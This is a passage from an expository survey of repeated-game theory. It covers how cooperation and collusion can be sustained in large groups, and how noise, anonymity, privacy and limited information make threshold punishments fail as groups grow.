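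The same rule can sustain exactly k + 1 contributors. Suppose k + 1 players follow T_k and the rest never contribute. Each contributor then sees exactly k others, so if one stops, they all stop. A contributor gets (k + 1)/N − c in every round, and a contributor who defects gets k/N once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is a best reply when

δ ≥ (cN − 1)/k

For ten players and c = 0.4, the possibilities are as follows.

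| k | Contributors | Contributor's payoff | Free rider's payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.6 | no free riders | 0.33 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | impossible |

The free riders must be players who never contribute, whatever the others do. If they also followed T_k, they would see k + 1 contributors and contribute too, and then any one player could stop contributing without affecting the others. Free riders always get 0.4 more than contributors, so everyone would rather be a free rider, and the theory doesn't determine who becomes one.

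### One bit, or the whole record

The strictest rule requires players to know only whether everyone contributed. Sugaya and Wolitzky use the same payoffs in an example where players see only a public signal, which is 0 if everyone cooperated and 1 if anyone defected. The signal carries one bit per round, compared with N bits for a full record of who did what, yet it can support cooperation in a group of any size. They describe the range of discount factors that work as independent of N. The critical value does rise slightly with N, as in the calculation above, but any δ of at least c is enough for every N.

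The example requires players who never make mistakes. *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018) likewise notes that a group version of tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium only if the probability of error is exactly zero.

A full record doesn't lower the critical discount factor, but it makes punishment much less costly for the group. Suppose that after one player defects, the defector has to contribute alone for one round while the others rest, and then everyone resumes. If the defector refuses, the punishment starts again. Defecting saves c − 1/N, and the punishment reduces the defector's payoff in the next round from 1 − c to 1/N − c, a loss of 1 − 1/N. It deters defection if

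δ(1 − 1/N) ≥ c − 1/N

which gives the same critical value as permanent punishment. The same inequality makes the defector willing to accept the punishment, since refusing would save c − 1/N now and cost 1 − 1/N a round later. The group loses one round of cooperation instead of all future rounds. Players who see only the one-bit signal can't use this rule, because the signal is 1 in the punishment round whether or not the defector contributes.

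### Can such a rule become common?

A player has reason to follow the strictest rule only if everyone else does. In evolutionary models, players meet in groups, and strategies that earn more become more common. These models show whether a rule can spread when few players follow it at first.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1988 that reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players, according to Takezawa's summary in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*.

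As a simplified case, suppose groups form at random from a large population in which everyone either follows the strictest rule or never contributes. If a group has even one defector, the followers contribute once and then stop, so they gain only when the whole group follows the rule. With c = 0.4 and δ = 0.99, and groups of three, followers do better than defectors only if they already make up more than about 3 percent of the population. That threshold rises to 56 percent for groups of ten and 99.5 percent for groups of a thousand. The rule is therefore far harder to establish among a thousand players than among ten, even though the critical discount factor is almost the same.

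A lower threshold is easier to establish, but it doesn't spread to the whole population. In groups of ten with k = 5, followers start to do better than defectors once they make up about 21 percent of the population. Their share then grows only to about 40 percent, because in a group with more than six followers, any one of them would do better by defecting. When followers make up 40 percent of the population, only about one group in six has enough of them to keep contributing.

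Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, examine how much it helps if groups consist partly of relatives, who are more likely to share a strategy. They consider a rule under which players cooperate in the first round and continue as long as at least a fraction θ of the group cooperated in the previous one. For large groups that interact for many rounds, say r, the rule can spread from rarity if relatedness is above approximately

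R = L / (L + ln((r − 1)v/u)), where L = −ln(1 − θ)

Here v is a cooperator's payoff per round when exactly a fraction θ of the group cooperates, and u is the loss from cooperating alone. In the public goods game with c = 0.4 and 100 rounds, the formula gives a required relatedness of 0.18 for θ = 0.5 and 0.32 for θ = 0.9. For comparison, relatedness is 0.125 between first cousins, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0.5 between full siblings. Boyd and colleagues show that the formula, if anything, overestimates the required relatedness.

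Group size doesn't appear in the formula, although in earlier models by Boyd and others, relatedness helped much less in larger groups. In those models, the group was a sample of individuals with a constant relatedness to one another. In real populations, shared ancestry is clustered, so if two members inherited the same gene from a common ancestor, the other members are more likely to have it too. This makes groups with many cooperators more common than in the earlier models.

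Boyd and colleagues also find that rules with low thresholds lead to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, as in the example with k = 5. They compare this to public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They doubt that such rules can explain near-universal participation, such as in warfare among the Turkana, an East African people without formal coercive institutions, and consider punishment of non-contributors a more likely explanation. If members punish whenever enough others are willing to, a modest share of punishers can make everyone else contribute, so the threshold can be low without leaving most people free to defect.

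Later models without relatives allow for chance in small populations. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) report in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* that rules of the form "cooperate if at least M members did" were very successful in earlier work of this kind, with a particular M working best for each group size. They simulate and analyse all strategies that depend only on how many members contributed in the previous round. There are 128 such strategies for groups of five and 4,096 for groups of ten. The population has 100 members, who tend to imitate those with higher payoffs, and each group plays 25 rounds on average.

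In groups of two to ten, the strategy that prevails is called All-or-None. Its users cooperate after a round in which everyone cooperated or everyone defected, and otherwise defect. If one player defects by mistake, everyone defects in the next round, and since that round is unanimous, they all return to cooperation. A simple threshold rule can't do this, because it never responds to universal defection by cooperating. In the public goods game with c = 0.4, this single round of punishment deters defection if δ is at least 0.5 with ten players or 0.67 with a thousand. If c is well above one half, it doesn't deter defection at any δ.

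These results are milder than those of 1988 partly because the dilemma is milder. In the main comparison of group sizes, each contribution returns 85 percent of its cost to the contributor whatever the group's size, whereas in the public goods game above the return falls in proportion to 1/N. Groups of ten are also weak evidence about groups of a thousand. Pinheiro and colleagues assume that players do the opposite of what they intend 5 percent of the time, so when ten players all mean to contribute, all ten do so in only about 60 percent of rounds. All-or-None is also hard to establish, since in groups of five it beats unconditional defection only once enough of the population uses it.

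### Responding by degrees

Takezawa calls the 1988 conclusion premature because it depends on players who either cooperate or stop. The results change significantly if players instead adjust their contributions continuously to the others' average.

In a large group, however, a gradual response gives each player little reason to contribute. Suppose everyone in the public goods game starts by contributing fully and then matches the others' average contribution in the previous round. A player who stops contributing lowers that average by only 1/(N − 1), so the others' contributions decline slowly. With c = 0.4, the rule is a best reply to itself if δ is at least 0.82 with ten players, or at least 0.9985 with a thousand. For large N, the discount rate 1 − δ can be at most about 1.5/N, so this rule, unlike the strictest threshold rule, requires more patience as the group grows.

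Group size also matters in simulations of similar rules. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, players can use proportional tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round. Small groups behave much like pairs in a prisoner's dilemma, while larger groups favour selfish strategies. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) studies players who remember how many members contributed in each of several past rounds, and finds that smaller groups and longer memories both favour cooperation.

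Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, a review of the biological literature, argue that in realistic conditions the response to any one individual's past behaviour weakens rapidly as groups grow, partly because members have to keep track of more people. They conclude that reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation in very large groups. The strictest threshold rule avoids this problem only because the model assumes that everyone notices every defection and responds fully to it. Powers and Lehmann add that the benefits of helping usually level off as more individuals help. In the public goods game, however, a thousand contributors produce a hundred times as much as ten. If limited land or food prevented this, the benefit to each member could fall below c, and then no amount of patience would make full contribution worthwhile.

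### Infinitely many players

Doncel and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show how equilibria based on punishing individuals disappear in the mean field limit. Each player is either a cooperator or a defector and occasionally has a chance to switch. If m_C and m_D are the shares of cooperators and defectors, the costs per unit of time are

- m_C + 3m_D for a cooperator
- 2m_D for a defector

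Since the shares add up to 1, cooperating always costs 1 more than defecting. In an infinite population, one player's choice doesn't change the shares, so each player saves 1 by defecting. In the only equilibrium, everyone defects, at a cost of 2 each.

In a finite population, suppose players cooperate only if everyone is currently a cooperator. Doncel and colleagues discount costs at time t by e^(−βt), so permanent cooperation has a total cost of 1/β. If one player defects, the others follow as their turns come, and after time t the share of defectors is about 1 − e^(−t). When N is large, the first defector's total cost is at least about

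2 / (β(β + 1))

This is more than 1/β whenever β is below 1. At β = 0.1, for instance, cooperating costs 10 and defecting costs at least 18.2. Cooperation, with a cost of 1 per unit of time, is therefore an equilibrium however large the finite population is, but not in the infinite game. They conclude that in this sense the folk theorem "does not scale to the mean field limit".

The equilibrium in the finite game requires players to react when the share of cooperators, m_C, falls from 1 to 1 − 1/N. In an infinite population, a single defector leaves the share at 1, so the others cannot react. They could still punish a group of defectors that made up a positive fraction of the population. Doncel and colleagues note that the abrupt change in behaviour at m_C = 1 is crucial. If players had to respond gradually to changes in the shares, their reaction to a single defector would fade as N grew.

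The problem can also arise when the game has a known end. Doncel and colleagues add a third action, "punish", which gives the one-round game a second equilibrium that is worse for everyone than mutual defection. The threat of moving to this equilibrium can sustain cooperation in the early rounds. Everyone defects in the final rounds, so nobody has a reason to deviate then. Again, this works for large finite populations but not for an infinite one.

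Even in an infinitely large group, players can punish someone who deviates if everyone sees each individual's actions. *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) studies games with infinitely many players, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each player has finitely many actions, and payoffs depend only on what happens in the long run. The paper proves that an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε above zero. The players follow a fixed sequence of actions, and if one deviates, the others notice and punish that player.

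In one example, each player chooses 0 or 1 and wants to be in the minority. The one-shot game with infinitely many players has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below one half. In the repeated version, a player's payoff is 1 for winning in all but finitely many rounds. Player i can then play 0 until round i and 1 from then on. In any given round, only finitely many players have switched to 1, so they are in the minority, and player i wins every round from round i onwards.

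The theorem excludes discounted payoffs because early rounds always affect them. The strictest rule in the public goods game still works with discounting. With infinitely many numbered players, a defector saves c once and loses 1 − c in every later round. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least c, which is the limit of the critical value for finite groups. If players could see only the share who contributed, the defector would save c in every round.

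A mean field model can therefore leave out equilibria in which large groups respond to individuals. This omission matters only if real players could notice one defector among thousands.

### Finding an equilibrium to play

In the public goods game, the way to punish a defector is obvious, but in other games it can be hard to compute. Halpern and colleagues review the problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-round game appears intractable in general, even with two players. Researchers hoped that repeated games would be easier because the folk theorem provides so many equilibria, and in 2005 Michael Littman and Peter Stone found an efficient algorithm for two-player repeated games.

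Christian Borgs and colleagues showed in 2010 that repeating a game with three or more players doesn't remove the difficulty of finding an equilibrium. They convert any one-round game into a repeated game with one additional player, so that finding an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game is as hard as finding one of the original. Their result covers ε-equilibria as well as exact ones, as long as ε and the discount rate are not extremely small.

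Punishment is difficult partly because several punishers may need to coordinate while remaining unpredictable. Suppose a defector picks heads or tails in each round and loses only if both punishers pick the opposite side. If the punishers toss separate coins, they succeed a quarter of the time, and no other way of choosing independently guarantees them more. If they share a coin toss that the defector cannot see, they always pick the same side and succeed half the time. A program can efficiently compute the best coordinated punishment, but the punishers need a shared source of secret randomness to carry it out.

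Halpern and colleagues propose that the players create this secret themselves. They assume that players are computer programs with limited running time, that they remember earlier calculations, and that secure public-key encryption exists. (Public-key encryption lets people exchange secrets even if others can read all their messages.) The equilibrium then has three stages:

1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions.
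2. If someone deviates, the others use their moves in the game to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number.
3. They use this number to generate coordinated moves that look random to the deviator, and punish the deviator forever.

The deviator sees every move but doesn't have the computing power to break the encryption. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can find an ε-Nash equilibrium efficiently. The ε is needed partly because a player might guess the secret by luck. Borgs and colleagues also limit the players' computing power, but they require the equilibrium to withstand every deviation, including ones no efficient program could compute.

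Halpern and colleagues also construct a version in which the threats are credible. Punishments last for a limited time, so the punishers are willing to carry them out, and the players regularly change their encryption keys. They need new keys because, for any given key, some program already contains the secret, even if nobody can find it efficiently.

The efficient algorithm applies to a fixed number of players. In a general game with 100 players and two actions each, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of actions, so even listing the payoffs is impossible. Halpern and colleagues extend their result to large networks in which each player's payoff depends on only a limited number of neighbours. The public goods game also has a short description, because each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the number of contributors.

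## Why do collective punishments triggered by a threshold fail under noise?

The strictest threshold rule ends cooperation after a single failure to contribute, so it keeps players contributing only if none of them ever makes a mistake. Suppose 1,000 players try to contribute in each round, and each independently fails one time in ten. About 100 contributions then fail per round. The chance that none fails is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the rule almost certainly ends cooperation in the first round.

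The players could instead punish everyone only when failures exceed a threshold. This can work in a small group. In a large one, the threshold must allow enough failures that accidents don't constantly trigger punishment, but then one more shirker hardly ever changes whether everyone is punished.

### Price wars that nobody caused

The standard model of collective punishment comes from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Several firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. They all see the market price, but not each other's output. The price depends on total output and a random shock to demand, so a low price can result from either weak demand or a firm producing too much.

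The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they restrict output to keep profits high. When the price falls below it, they all switch to their Cournot outputs for a fixed number of periods. These outputs form a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game and earn the firms less. Then the firms go back to restricting output.

A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance, so no firm cheats, and every price war results from weak demand. The firms know this but still fight the price war, because no firm gains by cutting its output alone while the others produce their Cournot outputs. If firms ignored low prices, nothing would deter overproduction.

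Punishing accidents is expensive. Let g be the extra profit per period from colluding, F the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a collusive period, and T − 1 the length of a price war. Rearranging Green and Porter's formula gives the normalized gain over never colluding:

g(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F)

With δ = 0.95, F = 0.1 and price wars of nine periods, the firms keep about 59 percent of g.

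The firms punish everyone because they choose only output and all face the same price. Even if they suspected one firm, they could not hurt it without hurting the others. Green and Porter contrast this with firms that divide a market by region, where a firm that poaches customers is easy to detect and punish.

An early result suggested that collective punishments triggered by a threshold fail in large groups. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981), firms choose the most profitable trigger price and length of price war. As the number of firms grows, their total output never falls, and in the limit it reaches the Cournot level, so collusion no longer restricts output.

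### Errors that strike players separately

Green and Porter's shock hits the whole market at once, whereas Sugaya and Wolitzky give each player a separate source of error. A player's action determines only the probabilities of that player's own outcome, and chance affects each player's outcome independently. For example, a team member may work hard on a task and still fail. What the players observe depends on their actions only through the outcomes. Every outcome has at least some minimum probability π whatever the player does, and π stays the same as the group grows.

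In the simplest version, a player who cooperates produces a good outcome with probability 1 − π, and a player who defects does so with probability π. If π = 0.1 and 1,000 players all cooperate, there are 900 good outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of

√(π(1 − π)N) ≈ 9.5

A single defector lowers the expected total by only 0.8 regardless of the number of players, while the standard deviation with 10,000 players is 30. A large population makes threshold punishments less reliable because random fluctuations become large relative to one player's effect. It helps a scrip system, where what matters is that the fluctuations become small relative to the total.

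### The best way to punish everyone

If the players can see every individual outcome but any punishment must hit them all equally, they should punish after the outcome patterns that a defection makes relatively more likely. With π = 0.1, a defector is nine times as likely as a cooperator to produce a bad outcome, and one ninth as likely to produce a good one. Since the punishment has to deter every player, Sugaya and Wolitzky average these ratios over the group, and the average depends only on how many outcomes are bad.

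The best collective scheme is therefore a tail test. If the number of good outcomes is below the threshold, the punishment is as severe as possible, and above it there is none. (Exactly at the threshold, the players may need to randomize.)

Collective punishment triggered by a threshold does not use information about who produced the bad outcomes. A signal that shows only whether the group passed the test therefore works as well as a complete record, so better monitoring cannot prevent it from failing.

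### Two conditions that pull apart

Let ν be the gain from defecting for one round and ū the range of payoffs in the stage game. Let τ be the penalty, each player's total discounted loss when the group fails the test. A player can lose at most ū in any round, so τ cannot exceed ū/(1 − δ).

A defection matters only when the other players' outcomes leave the group exactly at the edge, so that one more good outcome would decide whether it passes. In that case, the player is pivotal. To deter defection, the penalty must satisfy

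(probability of being pivotal) × τ ≥ ν

The group also fails the test by accident, and the expected cost of these mistakes can't exceed everything at stake in a round:

(probability of failing the test) × τ ≤ ū

In a large group, the number of good outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution. Let z* be the position of the threshold in standard deviations from the average, φ(z*) the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and Φ(z*) the area to its left. The probability of being pivotal is about φ(z*)/√(π(1 − π)N), and the probability of failing is Φ(z*). Dividing the first condition by the second gives

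φ(z*)/Φ(z*) ≥ ν√(π(1 − π)N)/ū

When the threshold is well below the average, the left side is approximately the distance |z*|. The right side grows with the square root of N, so the threshold must move further into the tail as N grows.

With π = 0.1, ν = 0.2, ū = 1, N = 1,000 and the threshold at the average of 900, a player is pivotal with probability 0.042. The penalty must therefore be at least 0.2/0.042, or about 4.8. The group fails half the time, so the expected loss is 2.4 per round, more than the maximum of 1.

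Lowering the threshold makes a player less likely to be pivotal and the group less likely to fail, but the probability of failing falls faster. At 1.45 standard deviations below the average, or about 886 good outcomes, a player is pivotal with probability 0.0147 and the group fails with probability 0.073. The penalty must then be 13.6, so the average loss is 1 per round, which just meets the second condition. A penalty that large is possible only if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 13.6, so the discount rate 1 − δ can be at most about 0.073.

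With 10,000 players, a threshold 1.45 standard deviations below the average would require a penalty of 43 and reduce payoffs by 3.2 per round. The threshold has to be 5.84 standard deviations below the average instead.

| Players | Average number of good outcomes | Threshold | Penalty needed | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 886 | 14 | 0.073 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,768 | 105 | 0.0095 |
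| 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,415 | 34,000 | 0.000029 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,825 | 380 million | 0.0000000026 |

In the last row, failing the test must be as bad for each player as losing the entire payoff range 380 million times. Between 5,000 and 10,000 players, each additional thousand reduces the highest discount rate by a factor of about six.

### How generous these limits are

The calculation follows a simplified argument by Sugaya and Wolitzky, which assumes that a defection always turns a good outcome into a bad one. A defection actually lowers the chance of a good outcome by only 0.8, and their full proof takes this into account. The calculation also uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate this far into the tail. With the factor of 0.8 and exact binomial probabilities, the limit is about 0.026 for 1,000 players and about 5 in ten trillion for 10,000.

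A scheme that only just meets both conditions also gives the players no benefit, because they lose the whole payoff range, on average, to mistaken punishment. For 1,000 players to lose no more than half that range, the discount rate must be below about 0.0004 in the simplified calculation.

The temptation to defect can also be stronger than in this example. In the public goods game with contribution cost c = 0.4, a player gains about 0.4 by not contributing, and the payoff range is about 1.4. With an error rate of 0.1, a thousand players would need a δ of at least 0.991, but δ = 0.4 is enough if nobody makes mistakes.

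Allowing an approximate equilibrium makes little difference. If players in the first example ignored gains of up to 0.01 per round, the penalty would have to offset a gain of 0.19 instead of 0.2. The highest discount rate for 10,000 players would rise from about 3 in a billion to 16 in a billion.

In the 1970s, the economist James Mirrlees analysed contracts based on tail tests, which impose rare but severe penalties. A contract can in principle impose an enormous fine, but players in a repeated game can only withhold future cooperation, and discounting limits the value of that cooperation.

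The same difficulty can arise with only two players if the noise grows instead of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky relate their result to earlier work by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz, in which two firms adjust their output very frequently. Shorter periods lower the discount rate per period but make each observation noisier. Collusion through shared punishment fails because a tail test requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with the variance of the noise, and here it grows only in proportion to the variance.

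### Which equilibria the theorem covers

The symmetric case above is a strongly symmetric equilibrium, in which all players have the same expected future payoff after every public history, as in a price war among identical firms. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove their result for a broader class, which they call co-linear equilibria (team equilibria in an earlier version). Strategies in these equilibria depend on public information and remain an equilibrium after every public history. Whenever public events change player 1's expected future payoff, they change player i's by a constant bᵢ times as much.

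If every bᵢ is 1, everyone gains and loses equally. If b₂ is instead 0.5, a price war lowers player 2's payoff half as much as player 1's. If some of the constants are negative, the players form two opposing camps, and whatever punishes one camp rewards the other. A co-linear equilibrium cannot punish one player today and a different player tomorrow while leaving everyone else's prospects unchanged.

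Under the theorem's conditions, such equilibria reduce to nearly myopic play. Play is ε-myopic if players could gain no more than ε, on average, by switching to the action that is best for the current round alone. The average is over all players and rounds, with rounds weighted by the discount factor. In the public goods game with c = 0.4, play is 0.01-myopic only if players contribute at most about 2.5 percent of the time.

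Now consider a sequence of games in which N and δ may both change, while the error rate never falls below a fixed π and the payoff range never exceeds a fixed ū. Suppose that for some ρ > 0, however small,

(1 − δ) × exp(N^(1−ρ))

grows without limit. Then for any ε > 0, all co-linear equilibria are ε-myopic from some point in the sequence onwards.

This conclusion fails only if the discount rate shrinks almost exponentially as the group grows. A discount rate of 1/N, or even 1/N¹⁰, does not shrink fast enough. Economists already knew that strongly symmetric equilibria lose some of the gains from cooperation when monitoring is noisy. The theorem shows that in large groups, such equilibria can barely motivate anyone to cooperate.

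### When players are patient enough

Collective punishment does work when players are extremely patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky note a converse result that a folk theorem holds for co-linear equilibria if errors are rare enough and (1 − δ) × exp(N^(1+ρ)) goes to zero for some ρ > 0. The players can use the most lenient tail test possible, which punishes everyone only if every outcome is bad.

With ten players and π = 0.1, this happens by accident once in ten billion rounds. A defector raises the probability to 9 in ten billion. To offset a gain of 0.2, the penalty must therefore be at least 250 million, so the discount rate can't exceed 4 in a billion. Accidental punishments are so rare that they lower each player's average payoff by only 0.025 per round. This loss is the same for any N, but each additional player multiplies the required penalty by ten.

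### Hume's thousand neighbours

Sugaya and Wolitzky present their theorem as a formal version of Hume's view that a thousand people cannot cooperate by threatening "the abandoning of the whole project". Hume blames free riding and the difficulty of coordinating so many people. The theorem gives a more specific reason. Even if all thousand agree on a plan and would carry out the threat, each knows that their own actions will almost certainly not affect whether the project survives.

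Whether players are patient enough depends on how many there are. In the example above, 1,000 players with δ = 0.99 meet both conditions, even after the correction for the factor of 0.8, although accidental punishments would erase much of their gains. With 10,000 players, no realistic discount factor is nearly high enough.

These problems do not arise when players can see each person's outcome and penalize one person without hurting the rest. Defecting raises the chance of a bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.9, so a penalty of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 after each bad outcome is enough to deter it. Mistakes reduce each player's average payoff by 0.025 per round, as in the most lenient tail test, but the penalty is small and does not depend on N.

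Large groups that do cooperate often punish individual rule-breakers rather than the whole group. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers who account for over 90 percent of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors its members' sales. Producers who break the rules can face searches, fines and legal action, and can lose their syrup and ultimately their farms. Fear of a general price war doesn't seem to keep individual producers in line. The federation has legal powers that players in a repeated game lack, so it illustrates the advantage of targeting individuals but is weaker evidence that a group could do this without outside enforcement.

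Targeted incentives can also fail. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), Sugaya and Wolitzky consider large populations in which some players might never contribute to a public good, whatever the others do. Voluntary provision is then impossible, even if the group can direct monetary rewards to contributors.

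## How much information about individuals does a large group need?

A group can penalize one member without hurting the rest only if it learns something about what that member did. Complete records are hard to keep, and in a large group a price or a total reveals almost nothing about any one person. Theorists first showed that when players see only such aggregates, play becomes nearly myopic as N grows and δ stays fixed. Later work measures the information and finds that the outcome depends on the amount per player relative to the discount rate.

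### Players too small to notice

Four years before the price-war model with Porter, Green studied increasingly large markets in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*. Unless firms have extraordinarily precise information, they cannot observe any single firm in a large market well enough to sustain collusion. Hamid Sabourian extended this work in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes* (1990). In these games, a player's payoff depends on their own action and on an anonymous aggregate outcome, which depends on how many players took each action but not on who they were. In a large population, even players who care about the future behave myopically in every equilibrium.

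Anonymity prevents punishment, since nobody can punish a person they can't identify, but noise has much the same effect even without anonymity. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, study one large player facing many small ones, whose actions are observed separately but with noise. If the large player's number of actions stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria converge to those of a game with a continuum of small players, none of whom matters individually. Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky also drop anonymity in *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* (2001). They trace the results of Green and Sabourian to a limit on how many players can be pivotal.

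The variance of a pass-or-fail signal limits how much individual players can influence it. Suppose that players who cooperate produce good outcomes with probability 0.9, independently of each other, and that the group sees only a pass or a fail. The signal can follow any rule, including one that gives some players more weight than others. A player's influence is the amount by which their outcome changes the probability of a pass. Each player's outcome accounts for 0.9 × 0.1 × influence² of the signal's variance. Because the outcomes are independent, these shares add up, and their sum can't exceed 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail signal can have. The squared influences of all players therefore add up to at most 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8.

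At most 277 players can have an influence of 0.1 or more, whether the group has a thousand players or a million. The average influence is at most 0.053 in a group of a thousand and 0.0017 in a group of a million.

### Signals that protect privacy

Computer scientists have a standard way of saying that published data reveal little about any one person. They call it differential privacy, and they developed it to protect people whose records are in a database. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, apply it to what players observe. A signal is differentially private with parameters p and q if, whenever one player changes action, every set E of possible signals satisfies

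P(E after the change) ≤ eᵖ × P(E before the change) + q

(Pai and colleagues call the parameters ε and γ, letters that already have other meanings here.) The condition applies to every possible change and its reverse, so it limits falls in probability as well as rises. If p and q are both close to zero, someone who sees the signal learns almost nothing about what a particular player did.

Such a signal can't discipline anyone. Put payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that a player could gain g in the current round by deviating. In normalized payoff, this gain is worth (1 − δ)g. The only cost is that the others may see a different signal and treat the player worse from the next round on. Changing action shifts the probability of any set of signals by at most p + q, and everything that can happen afterwards is worth between 0 and 1. The expected loss is therefore at most δ(p + q). In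 equilibrium the loss must be at least as large as the gain, so

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (p + q)

Pai and colleagues show that this holds after every public history in equilibria where strategies depend on public signals. A similar result holds with private signals, but play is then close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, in which players may coordinate through private information.

In the public goods game with a contribution cost of c = 0.4, suppose that 1,000 players observe the share who contributed with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and that they learn nothing more from their payoffs. One player moves the true share by 0.1 points, which changes the probability of any set of announcements by at most 0.8 percentage points. The payoff range is about 1.4. At δ = 0.95, the threat of future punishment can offset a gain of at most 19 × 0.008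 × 1.4, or about 0.21, but a player gains 0.4 by not contributing, so nobody ever contributes. Contribution remains ruled out until δ reaches about 0.973 with 1,000 players and 0.9972 with 10,000.

Large markets are similar. Pai and colleagues study a version of the price-war model with many firms, in which the price depends on average output and a random demand shock. As the number of firms grows, each firm's effect on the price shrinks but the shock does not, so collusion eventually becomes impossible at any fixed discount factor δ.

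The folk theorem allows equilibria that are better or worse for everyone than any equilibrium of the stage game, but noise removes both kinds. Pai and colleagues point out that repeated games with many players may therefore be easier to predict than those with few, because only approximate equilibria of the stage game are left.

### Incentives on average

The bounds of Pai and colleagues and of the earlier papers apply to each round separately. Each bound allows the players' entire future to depend on the signal from a single round. This can be true of one round, but not of every round. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) get a stronger bound in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* by considering a player's average incentives over the game.

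They explain the intuition with performance reviews. Suppose that δ = 0.99 and that a player's future depends on a review of the last 100 rounds. If reviews were much further apart, the next one would be too distant to matter. Over 100 rounds, chance moves the number of good results by about ten times as much as in a single round, so one result decides the review with a probability of roughly one in ten. The review is worth about 100 times the gain from a deviation, so a one-in-ten chance of deciding it can offset that gain about ten times as strongly as if only a single round's payoff were at stake. Ten is the square root of 1/(1 − δ). A review based on only one round could offset the gain 100 times as strongly in that round, but would provide no incentive in the other 99.

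The precise result is

average gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

The gain is an average over rounds, weighted by the discount factor. The payoff variance measures how much the player's one-round payoffs vary in equilibrium. Detectability is the average squared proportional change in signal probabilities when the player deviates. If a good outcome has probability 0.9 when a player cooperates and 0.1 when the player defects, and everyone sees the outcome, defecting has detectability 0.8²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1, or about 7.1.

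The proof adds up variances. To deter a gain of g in one round, the signal must make the player's future payoff vary. The smallest variance that works is

((1 − δ)/δ)² × g² / detectability

The signals in later rounds provide new information, so each round adds a variance of this size. About 1/(1 − δ) rounds have significant weight, so the total is roughly (1 − δ)g²/detectability. This total can't exceed the variance of the payoffs, and solving for g gives the bound, apart from a factor of δ that the full proof accounts for.

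The averaged bound can be much stricter than the bound for single rounds. In the example with the noisy announcement, the detectability of not contributing is (0.1/5)², or 0.0004. At δ = 0.98, the bound for single rounds no longer rules out contributing, but the averaged bound still limits it to 6 percent of the time. For players to contribute half the time, δ would have to be at least 0.9975 with 1,000 players and 0.99998 with 10,000. With ten times as many players, 1/(1 − δ) has to be a hundred times as large, whereas under the bound for single rounds it would only have to be ten times as large.

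The improvement applies only to play over the whole game. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) note that it doesn't tighten the limit on what players might do in any particular round.

### Measuring what a group learns

Detectability varies by player and by deviation. Sugaya and Wolitzky use two standard measures from information theory to see how much information a group as a whole needs. As in their result on collective punishment, they use a noise model that gives every outcome a probability of at least π.

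The mutual information between the players' outcomes X and the signal Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y:

I(X;Y) = the average of ln( P(y|x) / P(y) )

where the average is over all outcomes x and signals y, weighted by how likely they are to occur together. With natural logarithms, learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth ln 2, or 0.69, which is one bit. Learning an outcome that was 90 percent likely to be good is worth only 0.33 on average, because it seldom comes as a surprise.

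Mutual information depends on how the players act. The channel capacity, C, is the highest mutual information over all the ways they could act, so C depends only on the noise and the signal. C is never more than the natural logarithm of the number of possible signals. A pass-or-fail verdict has a capacity of at most ln(2), or about 0.69, in a group of any size. A count of the good outcomes among 1,000 players has a capacity of at most ln(1,001), or about 6.9. A complete list of 1,000 outcomes, each good or bad, has a capacity of at most 1,000 × ln(2), or about 693.

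### From information to incentives

Sugaya and Wolitzky first relate detectability to information. Since a player's action affects the signal only through the player's own outcome, a deviation that changes the signal's probabilities a lot is possible only if the signal reveals a lot about that outcome. For player i with outcome Xᵢ, they prove that

detectability ≤ κ² × I(Xᵢ;Y), where κ = √2 × (1 − 2π)/π

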